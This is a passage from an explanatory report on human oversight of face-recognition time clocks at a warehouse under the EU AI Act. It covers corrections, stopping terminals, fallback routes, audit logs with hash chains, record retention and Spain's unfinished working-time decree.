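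The same correction can be an override in one system and a reversal in another. Suppose that at 10:00 the supervisor corrects the entry. Payroll has not run yet, so for pay she is overriding the result. If the software sent the shift manager an absence warning at 08:15, she also has to reverse the warning. She should only have to enter the right time once, and the software should work out which systems have already used the wrong one.

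In the 07:58 example, the supervisor made the problem worse at 09:00 by sending the worker back to the terminal, because the successful check created a convincing record of a late arrival. When a check fails and the same badge produces a match later that day, before the failure has been resolved, the software should link the two attempts and prompt the supervisor to choose the correct time. Unless the first picture is too dark to use, she can also compare the two pictures, which is easier than usual because they show the same clothes on the same morning.

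### Carrying a reversal to payroll, warnings and shifts

Suppose nobody corrects the 07:58 entry until 8 January, after the December payroll has deducted €15. The supervisor creates a correction entry that gives 07:58 as the start time and refers to the entry it replaces. The attendance program then sends the correction to every system that received the original.

Payroll has to recalculate the month instead of just adding €15, because an extra hour can also affect overtime or a bonus for full attendance. The employer has to withdraw the absence warning from everyone who received it. If it was the worker's third warning and led to a formal letter, the employer has to withdraw the letter too.

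Shift allocation is the hardest to repair. The program can recalculate the worker's punctuality score, but if she lost a Sunday shift because of the old score and a colleague has since worked it, the employer can only offer her the next comparable shift or pay her the difference. The allocation program should therefore ignore entries that are inconclusive or under review.

Each system should confirm that it has applied the correction, and the case should stay open until all of them have. The software cannot update a manager's spreadsheet or a report that someone has emailed, so it should list the people who received the old entry. It also needs a rule that automatic data never replaces a person's decision. Otherwise, an overnight import could overwrite the supervisor's correction with the old absence, and she might not notice until the worker complained again.

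AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests to confirm that a system meets the Act's requirements. The warehouse could create a false absence for a test employee, correct it after a trial payroll run, and check that the missing €15 appears on the next test payslip.

### Stopping one terminal, one site or the whole service

| What stops | Typical reason | Who can stop it | How workers record their presence |
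|---|---|---|---|
| One terminal | A dirty lens or low sun | Any supervisor on shift | At another terminal or with the supervisor |
| One site | A wrong clock or a damaged template database | The senior supervisor on shift | Team leaders mark their lists |
| The whole service | A faulty update or a security breach | The employer's head office, or the provider | Team leaders at every site mark their lists |

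Stopping a terminal should be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary stop uses some staff time, while a late one can leave hundreds of people with wrong records. A supervisor should therefore be able to stop a terminal without asking a manager first.

A terminal could also stop itself and alert the supervisor, for instance if it refuses five of 20 consecutive workers. At a 1% failure rate with independent failures, this would happen by chance in fewer than two in a million groups of 20. It would happen more often if several workers with bad enrolment photographs arrived together, but the supervisor would want to know about that too.

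Some faults require stopping only part of the system. If only the face comparison is faulty, the terminal can continue to read badges and record times. If the clock is wrong, the recorded times are wrong too, so the terminal has to stop completely. The supervisor should also be able to cut the link to shift allocation while the terminal keeps running, in case the fault is in the punctuality scores.

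The employer must be able to disconnect its own sites without waiting for the provider. A provider may also have to stop the service for all its customers at once, which for some will be five minutes before a shift starts. Every terminal should therefore enter the safe state automatically when it loses the service. AESIA wants the provider's manuals to describe the stop mechanism or procedure, so a buyer can check before signing whether the manual covers all three levels.

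### The safe state for attendance

A stopped attendance system is in a safe state if people can still enter and leave, the employer records their presence by other means, and no software automatically marks anyone absent.

Where the terminal also controls a turnstile, stopping it must not trap anyone inside, and a guard or a badge reader has to be able to let workers in. The employer also needs to know who is in the building in case of a fire, so the substitute record can't be left until the end of the day.

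The last condition depends on the payroll program. When a terminal stops, it should send payroll a message that it produced no data between, say, 05:50 and 06:40. Payroll then credits workers due to arrive in that period with the hours on the rota, unless a person enters something else. Without the message, payroll would treat the missing entries as absences.

Under this rule, the employer will pay some people who never came. If 300 workers were due at €15 an hour, 2% stayed away and no team leader noticed, the employer would pay €720 for six eight-hour shifts that nobody worked. If payroll instead treated each blank record as one hour's absence, the 294 workers who did come would lose €4,410 in total.

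The safe state is different for checks that do not control physical entry. A courier whose selfie fails should be able to take orders while someone reviews the picture, and a student should be able to continue the exam while a proctor checks her identity. A pensioner who fails an annual face check should keep receiving payments until the office has contacted her.

### Lost connections, queued entries and restarting

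Each entry that a terminal stores while offline needs a unique number so that payroll ignores duplicates. It also needs the time of the check, not the time of the upload. Until all the stored entries have arrived, payroll and the absence warnings should treat the period as a gap in the data. Otherwise, a worker who arrived on time could get a warning at 08:15 because her entry was still waiting in the terminal.

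Workers may also have signed a sheet during the outage. If the sheet shows 05:57 and the terminal later uploads 05:56, the software should treat them as one arrival. If the two times are far apart, a person should decide which is right, and the earlier time should count until then.

When someone stops a terminal in the middle of a check, the entry becomes inconclusive. Completed entries stay as they are unless the fault makes them doubtful. A dirty lens mainly causes false rejections, so matches made while the lens was dirty are probably correct. A threshold set far too low makes the matches doubtful, so the supervisor should put every match made since the setting changed under review.

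A fast clock affects everyone, so the software needs a way to correct many entries at once. If 200 workers each lost 15 minutes' pay, correcting their records by hand at one minute each would take three hours and 20 minutes. A bulk correction takes seconds, but a mistake in it would affect all 200 workers. A second person should therefore check it first, even if it only raises pay.

Before the system is restarted, someone other than the person who stopped it should confirm that the fault is gone. They should check the clock against a reference, confirm that all 500 templates are there and that the threshold has not changed, and test the terminal with a few volunteers. The fallback should stay open for the first shift after the restart. Workers who arrived during the outage should then get a message showing the hours payroll has credited to them.

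### Who may use the fallback

At the warehouse, the normal fallback would be for a supervisor to recognise the worker or check her badge against the rota, and then enter the time. This should be available to anyone whose face check has failed twice, new and agency workers without a template, people with an injury or a face covering, and anyone who has lawfully declined biometrics. The supervisor shouldn't ask for a medical reason.

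Using the fallback must carry no penalty. The system should record the time the worker reached the terminal or joined the fallback queue, not the time the supervisor got to her. Reports on her performance should not include her number of manual entries. If the employer relies on consent, a penalty could also make that consent invalid. The rule matters even where the employer does not rely on consent, because a worker who needs the fallback 11 times a month would otherwise be penalised for the employer's bad photograph.

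The employer may still count manual entries to find faults, and should offer a new photograph to any worker who has many such entries. Fraud could also explain frequent manual entries, but if the employer investigates only the people who use the fallback often, the investigation penalises them for using it. Random spot checks on both the terminal and the fallback avoid this.

### What the NIST and ETSI procedures offer

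Two published sets of procedures describe in detail how people should handle failed checks. Both concern identity proofing, which establishes who someone is before they receive an account or certificate, so neither was written for time clocks.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) provide for a "trusted referee", a trained person who makes the decision when an applicant can't complete the normal process. The organisation has to publicise this service, define which failures qualify, and record why it used a referee and what the referee decided. NIST recommends offering referees after failed biometric comparisons. It also requires an easy-to-find way to complain about failures and delays, and expects the organisation to assess whether complaints get resolved.

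Several of these rules would work well at the warehouse. Under one, someone who vouches for an applicant must have proved their own identity to at least the same standard, so a team leader who vouches for a refused worker should already have clocked in normally. NIST also says the different routes should provide comparable assurance overall. A shared PIN beside a face terminal would fail this test, because a colleague who couldn't pass the face check could type the PIN instead.

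NIST requires referees who handle failed fraud checks to receive a summary of the results. That rule would need changing, because the supervisor should see such a summary, like any note of past suspicion, only after she has compared the faces.

A companion volume from NIST covers repeated log-ins, which are closer to a clock-in. It requires a non-biometric alternative at all times and allows biometrics only together with a physical item, such as a badge. After five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system has an adequate live-person test, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. These limits are meant to stop attackers, but at a busy gate two attempts are enough, because a third would rarely help and would hold up the queue.

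ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, distinguishes manual, hybrid and automated procedures. In the manual procedure, an officer checks a physical identity document and compares the applicant with its photograph. In the hybrid procedure for applicants who come in person, software reads and validates the document's chip, and the officer compares the faces. Even the automated procedure requires an officer on site, so an unattended terminal on a night shift would not comply. The system alerts the officer if anything unexpected happens.

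For remote checks, ETSI allows software to compare the faces first, with an officer taking over if there is no reliable match. This is the best model for the warehouse. ETSI also allows the software and an officer to compare the faces in parallel, but the process must then stop if they disagree. Stopping could cost a worker her morning's pay, whereas someone applying for a signature certificate can usually start again, so disagreement at the warehouse should lead to a review instead.

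ETSI requires that officers who compare faces get yearly training, enough time, and working conditions that don't impede their judgement. A supervisor with 50 people waiting behind the refused worker has neither the time nor the conditions, which is another reason to let the worker start her shift and review the case later. But ETSI expressly excludes repeated checks of people the organisation already knows, so its procedures don't account for the supervisor's familiarity with the worker.

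### Overrides as a way to cheat

A manager who can correct attendance records can also falsify them. Cutting five minutes a day from the records of each of the 500 workers would save €13,750 over 22 working days, and each worker would lose €27.50, which many would not notice. A manager could also credit a friend with a shift the friend never worked.

These two kinds of fraud need different controls. Telling workers about every change to their records works well against shaved hours, because the person who loses money can object. The message should show the old and new times, the reason, who made the change and how to challenge it. A monthly total also helps, since few people will dispute a single five-minute change. But telling workers doesn't help against false credits, because a friend credited with a shift they didn't work won't complain.

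Random checks work better there. If HR checks one in ten of the entries that raised someone's pay, and a manager credits a friend four times a month, HR has about a 34% chance of checking at least one of those entries in the first month and a 92% chance within six months. HR would have to compare the entry with something the manager doesn't control, such as scanner logins. NIST requires controls against collusion wherever staff can intervene in identity checks.

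Every override should carry a reason code, such as "recognised in person", "clock wrong" or "left early". Codes make it possible to spot a supervisor who uses "left early" five times as often as the others. The list should be short and include an "other" option with space for a one-line explanation, because supervisors who can't find the right code will choose a wrong one.

Separate roles limit what one person can do. The supervisor can correct recorded times but can't change the threshold or the shift rules, and the technician who maintains the terminal can't change attendance records. A change that cuts pay needs a second approver who isn't responsible for the site's labour costs and looks at the evidence before seeing the supervisor's conclusion. A change that raises pay needs only one person, because a worker refused by the identity check shouldn't have to wait for a second approval.

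Spain's government plans a stricter rule in a draft decree on working-time records. The draft, which CEOE Cantabria's *Registro de jornada laboral* (2025) reproduces, has a separate article on making and changing entries. iAccesos (2026), a vendor's notice from July, quotes the decree's definition of a reliable record, under which nobody can modify an entry without authorisation from both the company and the worker, and changes leave an indelible trace. The decree had not yet taken effect in July. El Cronista's *Confirmado* reports that the labour minister had promised to approve it before the summer without significant changes, despite a harsh report from the Council of State.

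Requiring the worker's agreement would make it much harder to secretly cut recorded hours, though a manager could still pressure someone into agreeing. It would also let a worker block the removal of hours she never worked. In the proposed design, a disputed entry would stay under review until someone independent decided, but the Spanish rule, as iAccesos quotes it, does not mention such a review.

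### Queues, fraud and staff time

The warehouse needs one fallback for individual failed checks and another for when the whole system stops, because the supervisor can handle a few refused workers at the gate but not a whole shift. If 300 workers arrive within half an hour and each takes 20 seconds to sign in, one desk needs 100 minutes, so four desks are needed to keep up. Fifteen team leaders with 20 names each can mark their lists in three minutes, which uses 45 minutes of staff time in total and creates no queue.

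If the 110 impostors a month assumed earlier each claimed an eight-hour shift worth €120, a manual fallback that accepted everyone would cost the employer €13,200 a month, and more people would try once they heard about it. A single reviewer who is right 85% of the time would cut the cost to about €2,000 a month.

If a second, equally accurate person had to approve every rejection, and the two made independent errors, about 28 fewer genuine workers would have a shift rejected each month. More impostors would get through, at an extra cost of about €1,700. This works out at about €60 for each worker protected, half of what the worker would lose if the shift went unpaid.

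Reviewing 15 refusals a day at three minutes each takes 16.5 hours a month, and the second approvals take a little over six more. The employer should measure this time instead of relying on estimates. In its volume on managing identity risks, NIST recommends tracking failed checks, help-desk calls, requests for redress and the time needed to resolve them. It also requires organisations to watch for fraud committed through the redress process.

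Most sites probably have far fewer than five impostors a day. With five a month, the terminal and its reviewers would prevent about €430 of false claims, but the reviews and second approvals would still take about 13 hours, or €325 at €25 an hour. The saving of about €105 a month might not cover the price of the terminal, and the employer would have little reason to prefer it to a card reader.

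## What must the logs record, and how can they be trusted?

An override protects a worker only if someone can later establish what the terminal did and who changed the result. The warehouse's system log and attendance record can both help with this. The AI Act sets rules for the system log of a high-risk system but not for the attendance record, although workers lose money when the attendance record is wrong.

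### What Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require

Article 12(1) requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and Article 12(2) requires them to capture events relevant to three tasks. The first is identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. At the warehouse, this would call for an entry whenever the vendor installs a new model or somebody lowers the threshold. The second is the provider's monitoring of its product after the sale, where the logs could show, for example, that an update doubled the failed matches at several customers. The third is the employer's monitoring of the terminal, as the supervisor does when she compares the morning's failures with the usual number.

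These purposes do not include resolving an individual worker's dispute. A log that counted failed matches per hour without recording which workers were involved would support much of the monitoring, but it would not help a worker whom the terminal refused at 07:58. The better view is that traceability suited to a time clock includes tracing individual results, because a time clock exists to record individuals' hours, although a provider could argue that a log of hourly counts complies.

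Only Article 12(3) specifies what logs must contain, and it covers only remote biometric identification. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association, summarises the minimum as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The warehouse's terminal doesn't have to log these items, since workers knowingly present themselves to it. Ceiling cameras do, but the list has the same gap as the two-person check. It requires input data only for matches, so if the system fails to match a worker, the minimum log contains no picture showing that she walked past.

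Articles 19 and 26(6), which AESIA reproduces in its logging guide, require the provider and the employer each to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the logs sit on the vendor's server, the vendor and the employer could each argue that the other controls them. A worker will ask her employer for the logs, so the purchase contract should let the employer export them at any time during the contract and for some months after it ends.

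### The Spanish supervisor's attendance log

AESIA's guide includes a worked example of a log for biometric work attendance. For each identification, the system would record:

- the date and time at which it started and ended
- the reference database
- an image of the face it analysed
- the two or more people who verified the result
- the person identified, whether there was a match, the confidence level and any errors
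- the camera or other device
- the place and the purpose, which is to control the time worked
- any software or hardware change that could affect the system's behaviour

AESIA classes this system as remote biometric identification, so the first four items come from Article 12(3). A provider of ceiling cameras could use the list almost unchanged. If a provider of the warehouse's terminal copied the list, it would store an image of every face, which the Act does not require for that terminal, and add an unused field for a second verifier.

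The attendance example also lacks some fields that matter in a dispute. It includes the confidence level but not the threshold, so nobody can tell how narrowly a check failed. AESIA's general list of log contents includes the model version and its settings, which would cover the threshold. The attendance example also has no field for the reason behind a human decision, although AESIA's example of software for promotions has one.

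AESIA designed the attendance log to help prevent discrimination, and one suggested objective is equal accuracy for all employees. But no field records which group a worker belongs to, so the employer could not calculate error rates by group from this log. A separate test with volunteers would be better than keeping everyone's picture to sort workers later by apparent ethnicity, because it needs far less data.

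### Two standards on logging

Two standards are meant to fill in the details. One is prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard that DIN and other national standards bodies received for comment on 28 May 2026. The other is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical basis and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

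A provider cannot yet rely on either ISO/IEC 24970 or prEN 18229-1 for a presumption that its logs comply. In June, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page, now lists a 2026 edition of the international standard, but the European version is still a final draft. For prEN 18229-1, no stage after the public enquiry had appeared by early December. Its publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules apply.

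The drafts differ on who the logs are for. The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's operation for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log can meet that definition and still be of little use to a worker. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which contains the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, lists user redress as one objective that can guide logging.

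Several details in the drafts would help at a time clock. The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so the system could log that a worker was due at 08:00 and had no accepted entry by 08:15. That would alert the supervisor before anyone lost pay. The international draft treats a human override as a type of log entry, and requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. A buyer should read the documentation on failures, because a terminal that overwrites its oldest entries could delete them before the six months are over.

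VDE's summary of the international draft also covers what happens after an error, including retries, fallbacks, user notices and escalation. If Uber's log in the Manjang case had recorded every retry, it might have settled the argument about repeated selfies.

The European draft and the Spanish guide differ on which periods the logs should record. The draft defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so ceiling cameras that run from 05:00 to 23:00 could have one recorded period of use a day. Under the Spanish guide, from AESIA, the logs record the start and end of every identification, which is much more useful to someone who wants to know when a camera identified her.

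### The fields for one check

The table shows a possible log for the check at 07:58, with hypothetical values. It combines items from AESIA's guide and the drafts with a few needed for the warehouse's disputes.

| Field | Value | Question it answers in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 41207 | Is an entry missing before or after this one? |
| Time and time zone | 7 December 2026, 07:58:14, UTC+1 | When was the worker at the terminal? |
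| Clock source | Company time server, last compared at 05:30, 1 second apart | Was the terminal's clock right? |
| Device | Terminal 2, north gate | Did other workers fail there that morning? |
| Badge and template | Badge 318, template from March | Whose template did the software use, and how old was it? |
| Model version | 4.2.1 | Had an update changed the results? |
| Threshold | 0.580 | Had somebody changed the setting? |
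| Score | 0.562 | How narrowly did the check fail? |
| Outcome and cause | No match, picture too dark | Did she look like someone else, or was the picture bad? |
| Reviewer | Supervisor, staff number 27 | Who decided, and could that person change the result? |
| Reason | On site, scanner login at 08:04 | What evidence did the reviewer use? |
| Linked correction entry | A-23544 | Did the decision reach the attendance record? |

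The terminal cannot fill in the last three fields at 07:58 because nobody has reviewed the check yet. It also should not add them to entry 41207 later, since an entry that people can edit is weak evidence. Instead, the software should write a new entry that records the reviewer, the reason and the link, and refers to entry 41207. The supervisor's screen can then show the two entries as one case.

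Timestamps should be accurate and include the time zone. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires timestamps to be accurate enough for the role of the event they record. If workers lose 15 minutes' pay for being one minute late, a 30-second clock error can determine whether a worker is penalised. On 25 October 2026, clocks across most of the EU went back from 03:00 to 02:00, so 02:30 occurred twice. Without the time zone, a record that a night worker clocked out at 02:30 would not show whether they left on time or an hour early.

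### Pictures and other data to leave out

Under the GDPR, the employer may keep only the personal data it needs, which is a reason to be selective about these fields. The logs are too small for storage cost to be a reason to omit any. At one kilobyte a check, the warehouse's 22,000 monthly checks take up 22 megabytes.

Pictures are the most sensitive records. Once a check is accepted, the terminal no longer needs the picture. After a failed check, the picture may be the only way to tell whether the worker was there. Uber, for example, could not confirm Manjang's failed check until it recovered the selfie. The employer therefore has a good reason to keep the pictures from the day's 15 refusals. It may also keep a random sample of 15 pictures from accepted checks if a reviewer uses them to look for false acceptances. It would then keep 660 pictures a month instead of 22,000.

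If a worker uses someone else's badge to get through, there will usually be no picture to prove it. Keeping every worker's picture would solve that problem, but it would also create a large store of face images, mostly of people whose attendance nobody disputes.

The log should also leave out templates, since a template number already identifies the one the software used. It should not contain a medical reason for using the fallback, or the faces of people waiting behind the worker, which the terminal can crop out before it stores a picture. If the employer has a reason to record a supervisor's suspicion of fraud, it should do so in a separate file with stricter access.

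### How a hash chain reveals changes

Article 12 does not expressly require protection against tampering. AESIA expects logs to stay accurate and complete, and wants the employer to record who opened them, when, from where and with what permissions. Such controls keep most people out, but somebody always has permission to maintain the log. A hash chain can reveal whether that person has altered an entry, although it cannot prevent the change.

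A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and even a small change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates a link for each entry from the entry itself and the previous link:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is the new entry, h(i−1) is the previous link, the two bars mean the software joins the two texts, and H is the hash function. Since the software computes each link from the one before it, changing one entry alters all the later links.

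Readers can check a toy version by hand. Each entry is a time written as a number, and the starting link is 0. Each new link is the remainder after multiplying the previous link by 10, adding the entry and dividing by 97. Suppose a manager later changes 07:58 to 08:58 to hide that the worker arrived on time.

| Entry | As a number | Original link | Link after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:56, colleague accepted | 756 | 77 | 77 |
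| 07:58, worker refused | 758, changed to 858 | 73 | 76 |
| 09:00, worker accepted | 900 | 78 | 11 |

The link in the 09:00 entry no longer matches, even though nobody changed that entry. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at the entry the manager changed.

The toy function makes it easy to find another entry that gives the same link. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to do that. SHA-256 is free to use and fast enough that the calculations add almost nothing to the terminal's work.

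### Why an outsider has to hold the latest link

A manager with full access to the log can defeat the chain by changing the entry and then recalculating the links, replacing 73 and 78 with 76 and 11. The altered chain is then consistent. This is a serious weakness at the warehouse because the employer keeps the log and also gains from an unpaid hour.

The remedy is to give the latest link, and the number of the last entry it covers, to someone the employer does not control. Suppose the union received the link 78 on Monday evening. An auditor who recalculates the altered chain in January gets 11 instead, and so knows that something has changed. If links are sent daily, the auditor can also narrow the search. When Sunday's link still matches and Monday's does not, the change affects an entry made between the two. The links do not show who made the change or what the entry was before, so the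 employer still needs a protected backup.

The outsider could also be an external auditor or a timestamping service, which adds the time to the link and signs both. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, courts presume that a qualified electronic timestamp gives the right time and that the data has not changed since. The service never sees workers' names or hours, because the link does not reveal the entries.

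If the software sends the link once a day at 22:00, somebody could alter the 07:58 entry unnoticed during the day. Hourly links would reduce that period to an hour at most. Daily links are probably enough against a manager who trims hours at the end of the month, when the wage bill becomes clear.

A terminal that loses its connection needs its own chain. When it uploads its stored entries, the server can check that none is missing from the sequence. But a chain cannot show events that the software never logged, such as a retry that it did not count as an attempt.

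A valid chain also does not prove that the entries were true when they were made. If the clock was seven minutes fast, the terminal accepted a colleague's face, or a supervisor typed in a false time, the chain preserves the false entry. Likewise, the timestamp shows when the link existed, not when the worker reached the gate.

A smaller employer may not need any of this. If each worker gets a daily message with her recorded times, she has evidence that a manager cannot alter. The messages are also easier to understand than a hash chain. They are less reliable for workers who delete or don't read them, and they don't help against false credits.

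### The correction entry for 07:58

The attendance record needs the same protection as the system log, because managers who want to cut hours will change the attendance record. If the supervisor corrects the worker's start time on 8 January, both the original and the corrected time should remain in the record.

| | Original entry | Correction entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A-20817 | A-23544 |
| Written | 7 December 2026, 09:00 | 8 January 2027, 10:12 |
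| Start time | 09:00 | 07:58 |
| Evidence | Face match at 09:00 | Badge tap at 07:58, scanner login at 08:04 |
| Made by | Attendance program | Supervisor, staff number 27 |
| Reason | None needed | Face check failed, worker was on site |
| Replaces | Nothing | A-20817 |
| Effect on pay | One hour unpaid | €15 due |

Payroll uses the correction entry, while auditors can see both it and the original. If the supervisor had overwritten 09:00 with 07:58, the worker would get her money, but the record would no longer show why the December payslip was €15 short, and no one could count how often the terminal's failures had cost workers pay.

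The log entry "no match at 07:58" stays unchanged. A mistake in the correction would need another correction entry referring to A-23544. Each entry joins the chain when it is written, so a supervisor cannot backdate a correction to make a slow response look prompt.

### How long to keep each record

The AI Act requires the employer to keep the logs for at least six months, while the GDPR allows it to keep personal data only as long as it needs it. Workers can often bring wage claims after those six months, so the employer may need the logs for longer. In Spain, a worker generally has one year to claim unpaid wages. In Germany, the general period is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose, though a contract or collective agreement may shorten it. If the warehouse deleted the 07:58 entry on 7 June 2027, a worker in Spain could still claim her December pay for more than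 six months afterwards, but neither side could use the entry as evidence.

A Spanish warehouse could set a separate retention period for each kind of data. Keeping everything for as long as anyone might sue would largely defeat the GDPR's limits on how long personal data can be kept, and it isn't necessary, because few checks lead to a dispute.

| Data | When to delete it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
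| Pictures from accepted checks | Immediately, except for the sample | The comparison is over |
| Pictures from refusals and the sample | Two weeks after the payslip, unless there is a dispute | The worker has had time to notice an error |
| Log entries for accepted checks | After six months, unless there is a dispute | The AI Act's minimum has passed |
| Log entries for refusals | When the time for wage claims has passed | They may explain a missing hour |
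| Attendance record, with corrections | After four years | Spanish law requires it |
| Templates | When the worker leaves or switches to a card | The terminal no longer needs them |

The pictures should be stored separately from the system log. If the terminal automatically saved them in the log, the employer would arguably have to keep them for six months under Article 26(6).

Some decisions justify keeping logs for longer. Under the draft European standard, providers are to consider whether a harm is irreversible and, if it is, must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A dismissal for repeated absence is much harder to undo than an hour's lost pay, and it may rest on checks from a year earlier. The employer should keep every log entry used to justify a dismissal until the time for challenging the dismissal has passed. AESIA adds that nobody may destroy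 logs involved in legal proceedings without authorisation, and that every deletion must be approved and documented.

Workers can also ask for deletion under Article 17 of the GDPR. The employer may refuse to the extent that it needs the data for a legal duty or for legal claims. It could therefore keep the record of a worker's December hours for four years despite her request, but it could hardly refuse to delete a six-month-old picture from an identity check that nobody disputes.

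Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the calculation, so the software stores the entries themselves outside the chain. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to each entry and hashes the two together. Only that hash goes into the chain, as e(i), while the entry and its salt are kept in an ordinary database. When the entry is due for deletion, the employer deletes it and its salt, and the chain still passes every check.

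Without the salt, someone could recover a deleted entry by guessing. Five hundred badge numbers and the 86,400 seconds in a day make about 43 million combinations, which an ordinary laptop could hash within about a minute. Adding a few fields with a limited number of values would not slow it down much.

### Spain's unfinished working-time rules

Spain's duty to keep attendance records for four years is already in force. Talent24h's *Yolanda Díaz acelera el nuevo registro horario* (2026) adds that workers, their representatives and labour inspectors must be able to see the records. The labour ministry has wanted to make the rules stricter, mainly because of unpaid overtime, which reached about 3.09 million hours a week in the second quarter of 2026.

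Spain's draft decree would require a digital record and the worker's agreement to any change. Workers would make their own entries, get a copy at any time and receive a monthly summary with their payslip. If the system failed, the employer could use a temporary alternative and digitise those records afterwards, so the draft would allow the team leaders' lists at the warehouse. Europa Press' *Díaz afirma que el registro horario está culminando sus trámites* (2026) reports that trade union representatives would also have access.

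In March 2026 the Council of State, which advises the government, gave a negative opinion on the decree. It objected that the draft made no allowance for differences between sectors, burdened small firms and should have been a law instead of a decree (Infobae's *El Consejo de Estado se posiciona en contra de la reforma* (2026)). The opinion was not binding, but in July the government postponed the decree to September, partly over data protection concerns (Público's *El Gobierno aplaza a septiembre el registro horario para resolver las objeciones* (2026)).

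The decree was not approved in September. Europa Press' *Díaz no da "crédito" al programa electoral del PSOE sobre registro horario* reports that in mid-November the labour minister insisted the text was ready and accused the Socialists, the larger party in the coalition, of blocking it. The government then confirmed that it would not take the decree to cabinet before the election of 29 November, according to Infobae's *Las 10 propuestas económicas que se quedan en el tintero* (2026). Four days before the vote, El Plural's *El Gobierno se deja una larga lista de medidas laborales pendientes* (2026) still listed it among the unfinished measures.

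Spain has had a caretaker government since 1 December, and The Rio Times' *Spain's Cabinet Is Now Officially Caretaker* (2026) expects a new government in late January at the earliest. The conservative People's Party, which won the most seats, voted in 2025 against a bill that combined a stricter working-time record with a shorter working week. The party may have objected mainly to the shorter week, but employers should not count on the draft decree surviving in its current form. Correction entries and daily messages to workers are worth having under the existing rules, and would also meet much of the draft.

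### Can a log show that someone could have intervened?

A complete and unaltered log may still fail to show that human oversight was possible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, but it also applies to a time clock. One of the yes-or-no questions the paper considers about particular events is whether a human was able to intervene. The answer depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time to act when the decision was made. An ordinary log shows that an action took place, when it happened, and whether the system permitted it, but not whether anyone had that authority and time.

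According to Janssen, a record can be used to answer such a question only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses, for instance by marking a deduction as a decision about pay. It must also show the relevant connections between events, such as who had authority over that decision at that moment. A log without these may satisfy at least part of the recording duty in Article 12, but it cannot serve as evidence that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

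The first nine fields of the warehouse's log record precisely how the terminal refused the worker, but not whether any supervisor on duty had permission to correct the result, when she received an alert, or when the deduction became final. Uber's log in the Manjang case also did not record whether the support staff who answered Manjang's complaint could reverse the deactivation.

Janssen's argument is correct almost by definition, since a record cannot prove a fact it doesn't contain. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if the records in use already contain what is needed, and has designed an experiment to test whether they do, but there are no results yet. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one with a plain log, one with a log that also shows how events are connected, and one with a full record, which adds the legal classification. If the panel with the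 plain log did as well as the one with the full record on questions about connections, the criterion would be wrong or trivial for such cases.

The argument is also limited to a single record, but a court can combine several. At the warehouse, the rota shows who was on duty and the user permissions show what that person could change. Together with the log, they would probably answer the question. This is harder on a large platform, where support staff work in several countries and their permissions change often. In either case, this works only if the employer keeps the rota and the history of permissions for as long as the log, which Article 12 does not clearly require.

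It is simpler to add three fields to each refusal: the supervisor on duty who could override it, the time the alert reached her, and the time the deduction became final. These would help far more than the 22,000 monthly pictures, which do not show what authority a supervisor had. In the 07:58 case, the fields might show that she received the alert at 07:59 and had until 31 December to correct the entry. That would prove she could have intervened, and the employer would have to explain why nobody did for 24 days.

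## How can an auditor test whether the oversight works?

A log can prove that a supervisor had the time and authority to correct a failed clock-in, but not that she would have recognised the worker or that her correction would have reached the payslip. An auditor has to test for those at the gate and in the payroll program, but few of the people who might want such tests can demand them.

### Who may examine the system

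The provider assesses the system first, before selling it. If a face clock is high-risk because it monitors workers, the provider does this without an outside body, under the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. It verifies its quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. At this stage, the provider can check that the terminal has a working stop button, but not that the supervisor at this warehouse knows when to press it. For ceiling cameras, an independent body must take part unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications.

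Market surveillance authorities have the widest powers. *Article 74* gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to develop the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. That limit hardly matters for testing oversight, because they can measure how long it takes to stop the system without seeing its code. Article 74 also applies the EU's general product inspection rules to AI systems and the employers that use them. Those rules allow unannounced visits and the purchase of samples under a cover identity.

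An authority can enforce Article 14 only against systems that the article covers. Under the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the exemption for older systems depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a given type and model. A terminal that the warehouse buys new in 2029 could therefore be exempt if its design has not changed significantly since 2027.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents. The Act used to let them request these directly from companies, but they must now go through the market surveillance authority unless another law gives them direct powers. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, *Article 77* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets such a body ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. The test would cover the terminal's error rates, but perhaps not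 the supervisor's decisions.

Data protection authorities can inspect any biometric clock under the GDPR, whether or not it is high-risk. Some also have the powers in Article 77 of the AI Act. Cyprus, for example, named its data protection commissioner as one of the bodies with those powers, according to Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Labour inspectors rely on national law, which in Spain lets them see the attendance records.

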